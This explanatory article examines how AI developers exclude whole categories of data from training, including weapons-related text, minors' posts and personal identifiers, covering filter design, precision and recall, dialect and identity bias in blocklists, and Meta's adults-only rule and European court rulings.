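# Excluding whole categories of data from AI training: how the lines are drawn, what leaks across them, and how well it works as a safeguard

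## What it means to exclude a category from training data

Category exclusion means keeping every item of a stated class out of an AI model's training data. The class might be posts written by children, pages from websites whose owners object, or scientific papers on making viruses spread more easily. In ordinary data cleaning, developers drop spam, duplicates and garbled text because a model learns better without them. In category exclusion, they may also leave out documents that are accurate, well written and useful for training, to comply with the law, to respect the people the text concerns, or to keep the model from helping someone do harm.

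A rule excluding a category of data is harder to carry out than to state, because someone has to decide which of several hundred million documents belong to the category, and because the same information can reach the model by other routes. These two difficulties make up the boundary problem.

### Where in training a developer can remove data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The model acquires factual knowledge as a by-product, because storing some chemistry helps it predict the next word of a chemistry article. Developers count the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training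 Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's text data at more than 10 trillion tokens.

Midtraining, also called annealing, is a shorter late stage of training on selected, higher-quality data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their research models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then annealed them on another 50 billion, with extra weight on instructive and specialised documents. Annealing matters more to an exclusion than its length suggests, because specialised documents are likely to cover the specialist subject a developer wants to exclude. A developer who filters only the pretraining data may therefore let much of that subject back in.

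Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the two models to reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI also trained them to refuse certain requests.

A developer can intervene at several points along this sequence. Its crawler, the program that collects web pages, can skip a site. A filter can remove flagged text from the collected data before pretraining and again before midtraining. Data added later, which may include conversations with users and text written by other models, also need filtering. After training, the developer can attempt unlearning, which is further training to make the model lose or suppress particular knowledge. Anthropic says existing unlearning methods can fail to remove harmful content fully without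 damaging other abilities, and gives this as a reason for filtering the pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes safeguards that prevent a capability from developing, such as data filtering, from those that remove it after pretraining or only restrict access to it.

The timing matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor what users ask and block what the model answers. After an open release, it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset of their choosing. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently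 undo existing techniques for making a finished model resist such changes. This is why there is interest in keeping the model from learning the material in the first place.

### What decides whether an item belongs

Exclusions differ most in what determines whether a document belongs to the excluded category, which can be its source, the people it concerns, its subject, or when it appeared.

Source is the simplest criterion to check, because a web page has an address. Developers usually rely on robots.txt, a small file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The reasons are consent and copyright. European law generally permits text and data mining but lets rightsholders opt their works out, and robots.txt is one way to do so. OpenAI also excludes some sites that persistently infringe copyright, using the United States Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy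 markets as a signal. To protect privacy, OpenAI (2025) reports taking steps to exclude sites that mainly aggregate personal or sensitive information, so it does not have to judge each of their pages separately.

Other exclusions depend on whether the text identifies a living person, or whether its author or subject is under 18. The main reason for them is data protection law, followed closely by consent, since few people who posted something years ago expected it to train a model, and a child could hardly have agreed to it. The text often lacks the information needed to apply these exclusions; forum posts, for example, seldom state the author's age.

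Developers exclude data by subject matter when they are concerned about legality or misuse. Sexual material involving children is illegal wherever it appears, so its source doesn't matter. The biology and chemistry of weapons are excluded because they could be misused. Anthropic writes that such information could "enable bad actors with basic technical backgrounds" to build weapons of mass destruction. The company has run an experiment in which a classifier, a program that sorts documents into classes, found such material in pretraining data so that researchers could remove it. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, and people who make vaccines need it too. Researchers therefore divide the field in two. Maiwald and colleagues use "forget domain" for the inputs on which they want the model to do worse, in their case viral proteins, and "retain domain" for everything else. A filter succeeds to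 the extent that performance falls on the forget domain and holds on the retain domain. They note that two published biological models already use this approach. Evo 2's training data left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open's left out a large set of viral proteins.

The last criterion for exclusion is date. Every model has a cutoff because data collection has to stop. The cutoff is June 2024 for the gpt-oss models and 6 August 2026 at the latest for GPT-6 Astra. A researcher may also set an earlier cutoff, for instance to test how well a model forecasts events it cannot have read about. The earlier cutoff makes the test fair and has no legal or safety purpose.

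### From the written rule to the model's abilities

Suppose a developer wants a model with no knowledge of Whitby, a fishing port on the Yorkshire coast with a ruined abbey on the cliff. The developer's rule is to remove every document about Whitby from the training data.

A program can't apply that sentence as it stands, so the developer has to replace it with a test that a computer can run over the whole corpus. The simplest test drops any document that contains the word "Whitby". This also removes pages about Whitby in Ontario and people whose surname is Whitby. It misses a page on "the port where James Cook served his apprenticeship" and Bede's account of the abbey, which uses an older name for the place. The rule also doesn't settle what to do with *Dracula*, which has several chapters set in the town. The label, meaning the filter's decision on each document, therefore doesn't always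 match the rule. Actual filters have the same problem. The piracy list that OpenAI consults labels sites as persistent copyright infringers, but some such sites will be missing from it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove text that conveys knowledge related to biological weapons, but the first stage of their filter counted words from a list that included "pathogen". Developers can measure such errors and trade one kind against the other, losing more data to miss fewer items or the reverse.

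Even if the labels are perfect and every document about Whitby is removed, documents about other things still contain information about the town. A life of Cook, a railway timetable and a directory of lifeboat stations each hold a fact or two about Whitby, and a model that trains on enough such documents can learn a fair amount about it. The developer could remove every document that mentions Whitby, but would then lose most of what has been written about Cook. Even then, the information could return at a later stage if the developer used an older model to write practice material, because that material could include what the older model had learned about Whitby. OpenAI, for example, states that GPT-6 Astra's training data include text generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Biologists face a similar problem with proteins, because sequences that share an ancestor resemble each other. The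 widest filter that Maiwald and colleagues tested removes all viral proteins together with their close relatives from other organisms.

Finally, a model that has no information about a subject may still be able to do tasks that involve it. A model with no trace of Whitby in its weights can answer questions about opening hours and tides if someone pastes the town's visitor guide into the conversation, or if it can search the web. Even without any facts about Whitby, a model trained on text about forty other English seaside towns could plan a passable day out there.

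EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, which summarizes work by O'Brien and colleagues, describes a test of models trained on data with dangerous material filtered out. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which served as a safer proxy for information that would help someone build a weapon. When the filtered models had to answer from memory, they scored little better than random guessing. With the abstract in front of them, they scored only slightly below a model trained on everything. The researchers made this easier by always supplying the passage that contained the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about long laboratory problems, which require background that no single abstract provides. EleutherAI points out that a company that keeps its model's weights private could filter out a dangerous subject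 and then give only trusted users access to a database on it.

How much each gap matters depends on why the developer made the rule. If a website owner refused consent, removing her pages and any copies on other sites gives her what she asked for. Copyright protects her wording but not the facts, so the model can learn the same facts elsewhere without breaching it. A person who wants a home address kept out of a model gains nothing if the developer removes one page but three others carry the address. An exclusion meant to prevent misuse has to meet the strictest standard, because it fails if the model can still help with a weapon, however it became able to.

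### What developers report

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the stated purpose is transparency, so that people can exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, described as a "common minimal baseline". It includes a general description of how the developer removes illegal content, but the versions completed by OpenAI and Anthropic have no field for how much data the developer removed or how it checked the result. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80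 summaries, many of them vague or incomplete, and 46 models for which none could be found.

The developers' latest documents name some categories of excluded data but give almost no detail. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists pages that robots.txt closes to its crawler, sites on the piracy list, content illegal under EU law, and personal information, which it undertakes only to "reduce". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on data filtering, which names only personal information. The card for the earlier GPT-5.6 had also mentioned classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors; the shorter wording is not evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them. Anthropic (2026), in its overviews of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, describes its filtering methods as "including deduplication and classification"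 and names no category. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 adds robots.txt, paywalls and illegal content. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI names weapons-related biology, and it filtered their pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), gives a rare figure for the size of a reduction. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, which is far from excluding the subject. OpenAI also tested whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to a high level of biological capability and concluded that its own attempt had failed, but measuring how much the filter contributed to that result would require comparison with an unfiltered version of the model. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that no provider had described its filtering method, the amount it removed or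 the measured effect on the model, and attributed private companies' silence to competition and the fear of copyright suits.

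## How a filter decides what belongs, and what its errors cost

To turn a rule that excludes a subject into a working filter, people first define the category and label example documents according to that definition. They use those examples to compile a list of telltale words or train a classifier. The filter then scores each document in the corpus, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

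### From a definition to a removed document

A filter's definition of harmful content must cover how to treat documents that discuss a harmful subject without doing any harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides web pages into three classes. Toxic pages promote a harm, topical pages report on it or explain it, and safe pages have nothing to do with it. A guide to preventing suicide is topical, so a filter built on this definition should keep it. Two specialists labelled 491 pages independently, then discussed the pages they disagreed on and refined the guidelines. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even specialists with written guidelines therefore disagree about some pages, and errors in their labels carry over into any classifier trained on them.

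The examples used to train a classifier also have to resemble the text it will filter. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 papers containing the biology they wanted to remove and 66,360 papers on general biology. On the web, the same knowledge might appear in a lecture transcript or an exam, which a classifier trained only on papers could miss. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that another model had labelled.

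A word list takes the least computation of any test, since it only requires searching for strings of letters. A classifier also uses the surrounding text and gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is not necessarily the probability that the document belongs to the category. O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of their midtraining documents, and Anthropic's researchers set theirs at 0.939. These thresholds don't show which filter was stricter, because each classifier has its own scale.

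Most filters keep or remove whole documents, though *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. A filter meant to exclude children's posts has another source of error, because it often has to start from an estimate of the author's age.

### Precision, recall and rare categories

To measure a filter, researchers run it on documents that someone has already labelled and count the results. True positives (TP) are documents that belong to the category and that the filter removes. False positives (FP) are innocent documents that it removes. False negatives (FN) belong to the category but stay in the data. Three measures follow:

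- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed documents that truly belong to the category.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the category that the filter catches.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), an average of the two that lies closer to the lower one.

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 belong to the excluded category. A filter with 95% recall removes 4,750 of those and misses 250. If it also wrongly removes 2% of the other 995,000 documents, that adds 19,900, for a total of 24,650. The filter's precision, the share of removed documents that belong to the category, is therefore 4,750 / 24,650, or about 19%.

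In an ordinary test on 5,000 documents from the category and 5,000 from outside it, the same filter would wrongly flag only 100, for a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.96. On the full corpus its F1 is 0.32, entirely because the category is much rarer there. A precision or F1 figure is therefore a poor guide to a filter's performance on the web unless the test set contains the category in about the same proportion as the web does.

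A filter's measured precision also depends on which innocent documents are in the test set. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision on a test set drawn mostly from scientific papers. Precision fell to 44% when they added web pages, but all of those pages had already triggered the blocklist, so every innocent one was bound to count as a false positive.

Recall is harder to check than precision. A reviewer can check precision by reading a sample of what the filter removed, but checking recall requires finding what it missed. In the example above, a reviewer would have to read about 3,900 retained documents, on average, to find each missed one. Running the same filter again can't reveal its misses. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that its training set with 0% unsafe images has 0% only according to the labeller that built it.

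### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold removes more of the category, but also more documents outside it. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same corpus.

| Threshold | Recall | Innocent documents flagged | Category documents missed | Innocent documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
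| Low | 99% | 8% | 50 | 79,600 | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 250 | 19,900 | 19% |
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 1,990 | 67% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one correctly excludes 200 more documents but wrongly excludes another 59,700, or about 300 for each additional correct exclusion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the exclusion. F1 can't be used to decide this because it doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error may be than the other. The experiments in *DETER* (2026), which use medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, did not systematically vary classifier quality, so they don't show how much either kind of error changes the finished model.

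O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set their filter to remove too much rather than too little. Their blocklist removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, and the models lost little on general tests. The researchers concluded that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering". That is reasonable for a filter against weapons knowledge, where the developer can spare a lot of text. But general tests are a weak check on the damage, because false positives are concentrated in text that resembles the excluded category, which for this filter means virology and immunology. A model could do noticeably worse on questions about vaccines while its average score hardly changed.

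### Anthropic's experiment with weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment on filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers tried six ways of detecting such text, which fall into five general types. The type that needed the least computation used a list of names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how densely those names occurred in it. The next was fastText, a small and very fast classifier that works from pairs of neighbouring words. A third type compared an ordinary language model with one specialised in weapons-related text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the researchers classed the document as harmful.

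The remaining two types used a "constitution", a written set of rules about what counts as harmful. In one, the researchers put the rules in a prompt, trying two versions of them, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a fairly large and expensive model, to flag violations. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A version of Sonnet without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The prompted Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Sonnet over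 an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model, either alone or together with a second method.

The researchers then pretrained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). No score on the tests of harmless abilities dropped significantly at that threshold, although the mathematics results varied between thresholds.

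Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction. Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The filter therefore removed 2.9 points, about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The relative figure is rather imprecise because it divides by a small number. Within the stated margins, it could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The effect looks real, but the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that know the subject well.

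The researchers also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This supports the filter's precision but not its recall, since the samples excluded any harmful documents the filter missed.

Adding the prompted Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, and WMDP accuracy came out slightly higher than with no filtering. This happened even though Sonnet had been the best classifier on the test documents, and WMDP supplied the questions both for the harmful test documents and for grading the models. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Pretraining documents may differ too much from a model's answers to exam questions for success on the answers to carry over. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to put in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

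When a second classifier rechecks the documents a first has flagged, every harmful document it wrongly clears goes back into the training data. Enough of these mistakes could cancel the benefit of filtering, but they would not by themselves make a filtered model score higher than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so chance may also have played a part. Combining the fine-tuned classifier with the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing those names.

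### Whose writing a word list removed

The best-documented case of unintended loss comes from an older and much cruder filter, used to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 is drawn from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

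*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this step. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents, about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, about 21%. The removed documents were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. One would expect this when a single listed word is enough to remove a document, since longer documents have more chances to contain one.

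Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Of the identities they looked for, the list was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. They also read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Of those, 22% of the documents with "lesbian" and 36% of the documents with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

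Dodge and colleagues examined how often a blocklist removed different dialects of English, using a model that estimates a text's dialect from patterns in 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the documents that the model assigned to African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the filtered corpus. They advised against using any blocklist to build web corpora.

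Later work raises doubts about the dialect model. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check C4 documents the model had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents the model scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of people's own writing the blocklist removed. The direction of the effect has better support, because Deas and colleagues also ran a separate program that looks for 17 grammatical constructions, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and all 17 were rarer after the blocklist was applied.

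### Audits of newer corpora and filters

Many developers have since replaced or supplemented word lists with classifiers, which can take context into account, but the disparities persist. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora and found African American Language in as little as 0.007% of documents, though this estimate relies on the same doubtful dialect model. They then tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

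Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to the text around people's names in web pages from August 2024. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1%, and they generally also removed more mentions of women. The classifiers often disagreed about what was harmful. For example, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier from Dolma, an open training corpus. A developer who picks one of these tools also picks its definition of harm, which may not match the written rule.

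Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, behaved differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that these filters removed between 11% and 45% of mentions, with men losing more than women. About 90% of the sentences that other filters flagged as toxic survived the Wikipedia-based filter, and 69% survived the other quality filter. Quality filters may also remove the language of particular groups. *SLAyiNG* (2025) suggests that they may explain missing queer slang text in Dolma better than the toxicity classifiers do.

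In the most recent of these audits, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages overstate how much the list would remove from the web as a whole, because the sample contains only sentences that some filter had flagged. A list of slurs had much lower rates for both groups, but it flagged a larger share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

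Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. This is not an estimate of the false positive rate on a real corpus, because the annotators were two linguistics students and Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the automated systems disagreed.

Word lists and classifiers also leave a lot of harmful text in place. Mendu and colleagues used a language model to label a million pages from each of three collections. It labeled 4.1% of pages toxic in raw Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, a newer corpus that also uses keyword filtering. They then trained their own classifier to separate toxic pages from topical ones. Its F1 was 0.85 overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence, where most of its false positives were pages that only reported an incident. On a different test set of short texts, its overall F1 fell to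 0.73.

Keyword filters and classifiers both remain in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, drops lines in which certain keywords occur too often, a milder rule than C4's. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, reuses Dolma's toxicity classifiers. Outsiders can audit these filters because their makers name or publish them. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers no longer do so.

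## Excluding living people and minors

A rule that excludes certain people can only work if the developer can tell who is in the data. A social network has some information about each account's owner, such as a stated date of birth, but much less about the people who appear in posts. A wedding photograph on one guest's account may show eighty people, several of them children, and the caption may name some who have never used the platform. Checking owners takes one decision per account, while checking everyone who appears means recognising faces and names and working out ages across billions of posts.

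### Meta's adults-only rule

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filters posts by the age of the account owner. It says it trains its generative models, including the Llama language models, on public posts by adults. AAP's *Meta admits scraping Aussie data to train AI tools* quotes Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, telling an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that it was "not using data from accounts of under 18-year-olds".

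Senator Tony Sheldon then asked whether Meta would use public photos of his children on his account. Claybaugh acknowledged that it would, according to *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* (Evans, 2024). She also agreed that Meta had collected every post since 2007 that users had not set to private. She could not say whether this included posts that adult users had made before turning 18. Australians could not opt out, though Europeans could.

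A rule about the owner of an account therefore lets through several kinds of material that most people would expect an exclusion of minors to cover:

| Item | Does a check of the owner's recorded age exclude it? | What it would take to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Post by a 15-year-old who gave a true date of birth | Yes | Nothing more |
| Post by a 15-year-old who gave an adult's date of birth | No | An estimate of the user's real age |
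| Post that a 25-year-old wrote at 14 | Not if the check uses the owner's age today | Comparing the date of birth with the date of the post |
| Post by a child using a parent's account | No | Knowing who is using the account |
| Photo of a child on a parent's or school's account | No | Estimating the age of everyone pictured |

The old posts would be the easiest of these to exclude, since the platform already has both dates. Photos of children on adults' accounts would be much harder, and there are probably many of them, because parents often photograph their children.

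### The start of training in Europe

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish data protection authority, its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train AI on users' data. It informed European users that June, postponed the training after regulators objected, and began on 27 May 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) explained the terms that day in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). Meta would use adult users' public posts, comments, photos and videos, including all past ones. It relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, so users who didn't want their data used had to object.

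An objection covers only the user's own account, so someone who appears in a friend's photos has to ask the friend to object or to delete them. An objection also cannot undo training that has already happened. If a child's school posts her picture and it is used for training, she cannot reverse that by objecting when she turns 18. The Hamburg authority wrote that training data become "irrevocably incorporated" into a model and that current technology cannot remove their influence.

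Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, had tried to stop the training before it began, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May 2025. In its judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court recognised the gap in the adults-only rule. Adults, schools, kindergartens and clubs can all post data about minors, including photographs, and these can enter the training set despite Meta's precautions. The court also accepted that people who appear on someone else's account cannot protect themselves, and that nobody can object on behalf of an institution's account.

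The court nevertheless found the harm to those people too small to outweigh Meta's interest. The material was already public and search engines could find it. Meta had also partly de-identified the data, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as removing direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers. The court also reasoned that details about one person, if they occur only once in a huge dataset, are unlikely to come out of the model unchanged. This argument is sensible for a child who appears in one school photograph but weaker for a child whose parents post about her every day, and the court itself noted that the data on some individuals are very extensive.

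Meta told the court that it would handle deletion requests by leaving the data out of future training, so that the information would fade from later models. This does not change models already released, including the open-weight versions of Llama.

In *AI hot mess*, law professor Pesch (2025) criticises the judgment. She argues that the court knew too little about the risks to dismiss them, since researchers have extracted personal contact details and other training data from language models, including versions of Llama. She adds that Meta does not effectively stop minors from opening adult accounts with a false age and has no effective protection for those accounts.

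Later rulings have not settled the matter. After the Cologne judgment, the Hamburg authority dropped the urgent procedure it had announced against Meta, to keep the European position consistent. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a second application because it saw no urgency. An Amsterdam court had ruled against Meta in June, though for one person only. According to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)*, it barred Meta from using the claimant's data until the main ruling, chiefly because the use would be irreversible. All three courts were ruling only on interim measures. Meta has since issued new terms on using people's data for AI, and Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reports that people in the EU and UK can object to certain uses "for now".

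### Estimating a user's age

Because children give false dates of birth, platforms increasingly estimate ages. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, reports that Instagram uses clues such as posts about birthdays or school, the kinds of post that hold a person's attention, who their friends are and when they log in. Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably of school age. Meta's software also analyzes height and bone structure in photos. Other companies ask for a video selfie and estimate age from the face.

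The gaming platform Roblox says its face check is accurate to within one or two years for people aged about 5 to 25. An error of that size makes no difference for a nine-year-old, but it can cause a 17-year-old to be classed as an adult. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. eWEEK's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) notes that NIST found no algorithm clearly better than the rest, and that accuracy varied with image quality, age, sex and country of birth. Meta published no error rates for its own photo-based checks when it announced them in May 2026.

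The best public indication of what error rate regulators will tolerate comes from a legal settlement. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by most US states that it had designed its platforms in ways that harmed children's mental health. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that a federal judge entered the agreement on 26 August, with numerical accuracy limits and an independent auditor. The limits apply to minors whom a check wrongly classes as adults, and EFF (2026), a digital rights group, quotes them in full:

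| Type of check | Deadline | Limit for ages 16–17 | Limit for ages 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own methods | Within one year | 14% | 7% |
| Meta's own methods | Within two years | 10% | 5% |
| Commercially available methods | Within one year | 10% | 3% |

These limits govern which Facebook and Instagram users get a teenager's account, with its restrictions on time and content. They do not regulate training data. The California Attorney General likewise describes the age checks as a way to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13. The limits still help in judging an adults-only training rule, because a developer who applies such a rule to accounts repeats the errors of whatever age check it uses.

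Suppose a platform has a million public accounts, of which 40,000 belong to people aged 16 or 17 and 20,000 to people aged 13 to 15. If Meta's methods only just met the first-year limits, they would class 5,600 of the older group and 1,400 of the younger group as adults. An adults-only filter relying on them would keep the posts of 7,000 minors, nearly 12% of the minors with public accounts. These would be less than 1% of the accounts kept, so a reviewer reading a random sample of the retained posts would rarely see one written by a minor.

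The true number could be higher, because the limits don't count minors who deliberately trick the check. There is no limit on the opposite error, classing adults as minors, and EFF objects that those adults get only a right of appeal. For a training filter this error is fairly harmless, since the developer only loses some text by adults. The settlement doesn't require it, but a developer could set a much stricter threshold for training data than for accounts, and keep only posts from people the check estimates to be well over 18.

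Estimating age also requires data about children, so the general rule of excluding such data needs an exception. The settlement lets Meta keep data from users under 13 to the extent needed to develop, train and test the model that detects them, but forbids using the data for advertising.

Even a perfect estimate of the owner's age would miss children who use an adult's account. eWEEK reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, found that 54% of the 8- to 12-year-olds on social media were using a parent's or carer's account. The regulator estimated that about 1.3 million children in that age group used social media in 2024, so that would be roughly 700,000 children. Many of them probably only watch videos and so create no posts to train on. But anything they do post is linked to an adult's date of birth, and software that estimates ages from pictures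 can't determine who is using the phone.

### Who counts as a living person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Its preamble says that the regulation does not apply to dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules for it. Denmark, for example, extends protection for ten years after death. Information about a dead person can also be about someone living. If a woman died of an inherited disease, her medical history shows that her son may have inherited it.

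A filter for living people would have to find each mention of a person, work out who it refers to, and establish whether that person is alive. Software finds ordinary names fairly well, but linking them to individuals is harder. A 1987 newspaper report that John Murphy won a sailing race could refer to any of thousands of men. Databases such as Wikidata can distinguish famous people who share a name and usually record their deaths, but they leave out nearly everyone who appears in web text. Text can also identify people without naming them, as "the vicar who retired from the parish in 2019" would to anyone who lives there.

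Unlike documents in other excluded categories, a document about a living person can leave the category without any change to its text, because the person can die. A developer would need a default for people whose deaths it cannot confirm. Wikipedia's policy on biographies treats anyone born in the last 115 years as living unless a reliable source confirms their death. Applied to training data, that default would protect nearly all living people, along with millions who died decades ago. It would also remove most modern news, most court reports and any scientific paper that names its authors.

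No developer appears to exclude living people as such, and European courts have not required it. The Cologne judges considered the issue for data on health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters, which the GDPR protects more strictly. They accepted that Meta's dataset was certain to contain such data about people who had never made it public. They also said that no large dataset could realistically avoid this, that anonymising one was impracticable, and that getting everyone's consent was often not feasible. They held that, where a developer is not deliberately seeking sensitive data, the ban on processing it takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. This replaces a rule about a whole category with individual requests from people who mostly don't know they are in the data. Pesch considers this reading plainly wrong, because the GDPR does not list legitimate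 interest among the grounds for processing sensitive data. The judges left open whether the question should be referred to the European Court of Justice in the main proceedings.

### Removing identifiers instead

Developers usually keep data about people but remove some of the identifying details. OpenAI avoids sites that mainly aggregate personal information and has committed to reducing the rest. Makers of open datasets publish more detail. Dolma's makers search for email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They replace these with placeholders in documents that contain five or fewer, and drop documents that contain more.

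Automatic detection works best for identifiers with a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, so a simple pattern will find nearly all of them. Names and usernames have no fixed format, so software has to infer them from the surrounding words. *StarCoder: may the source be with you!* (2023), which describes an open model for writing computer code, reports that a detector trained on hand-labelled files found about 98% of email addresses but only about three quarters of usernames.

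Even a small miss rate leaves a lot of personal data in a large corpus. If a dataset contains 100 million email addresses, a filter that finds 98% of them leaves two million. Most of these pose little risk, since a model is unlikely to memorise an address that appears only once in its training data. The risk is greater for an address that appears on hundreds of pages, and the filter has hundreds of chances to miss it.

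Removing every identifier would not make the text anonymous. Both sides in the Cologne case agreed that Meta's de-identification did not fully anonymise the data. A post with the name removed can still describe a rare illness, a job and a home town, which together may identify one person. Photographs are harder to anonymise because the face is itself an identifier, and blurring every face would spoil much of what an image model is meant to learn.

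### Illegal images and personal documents in image datasets

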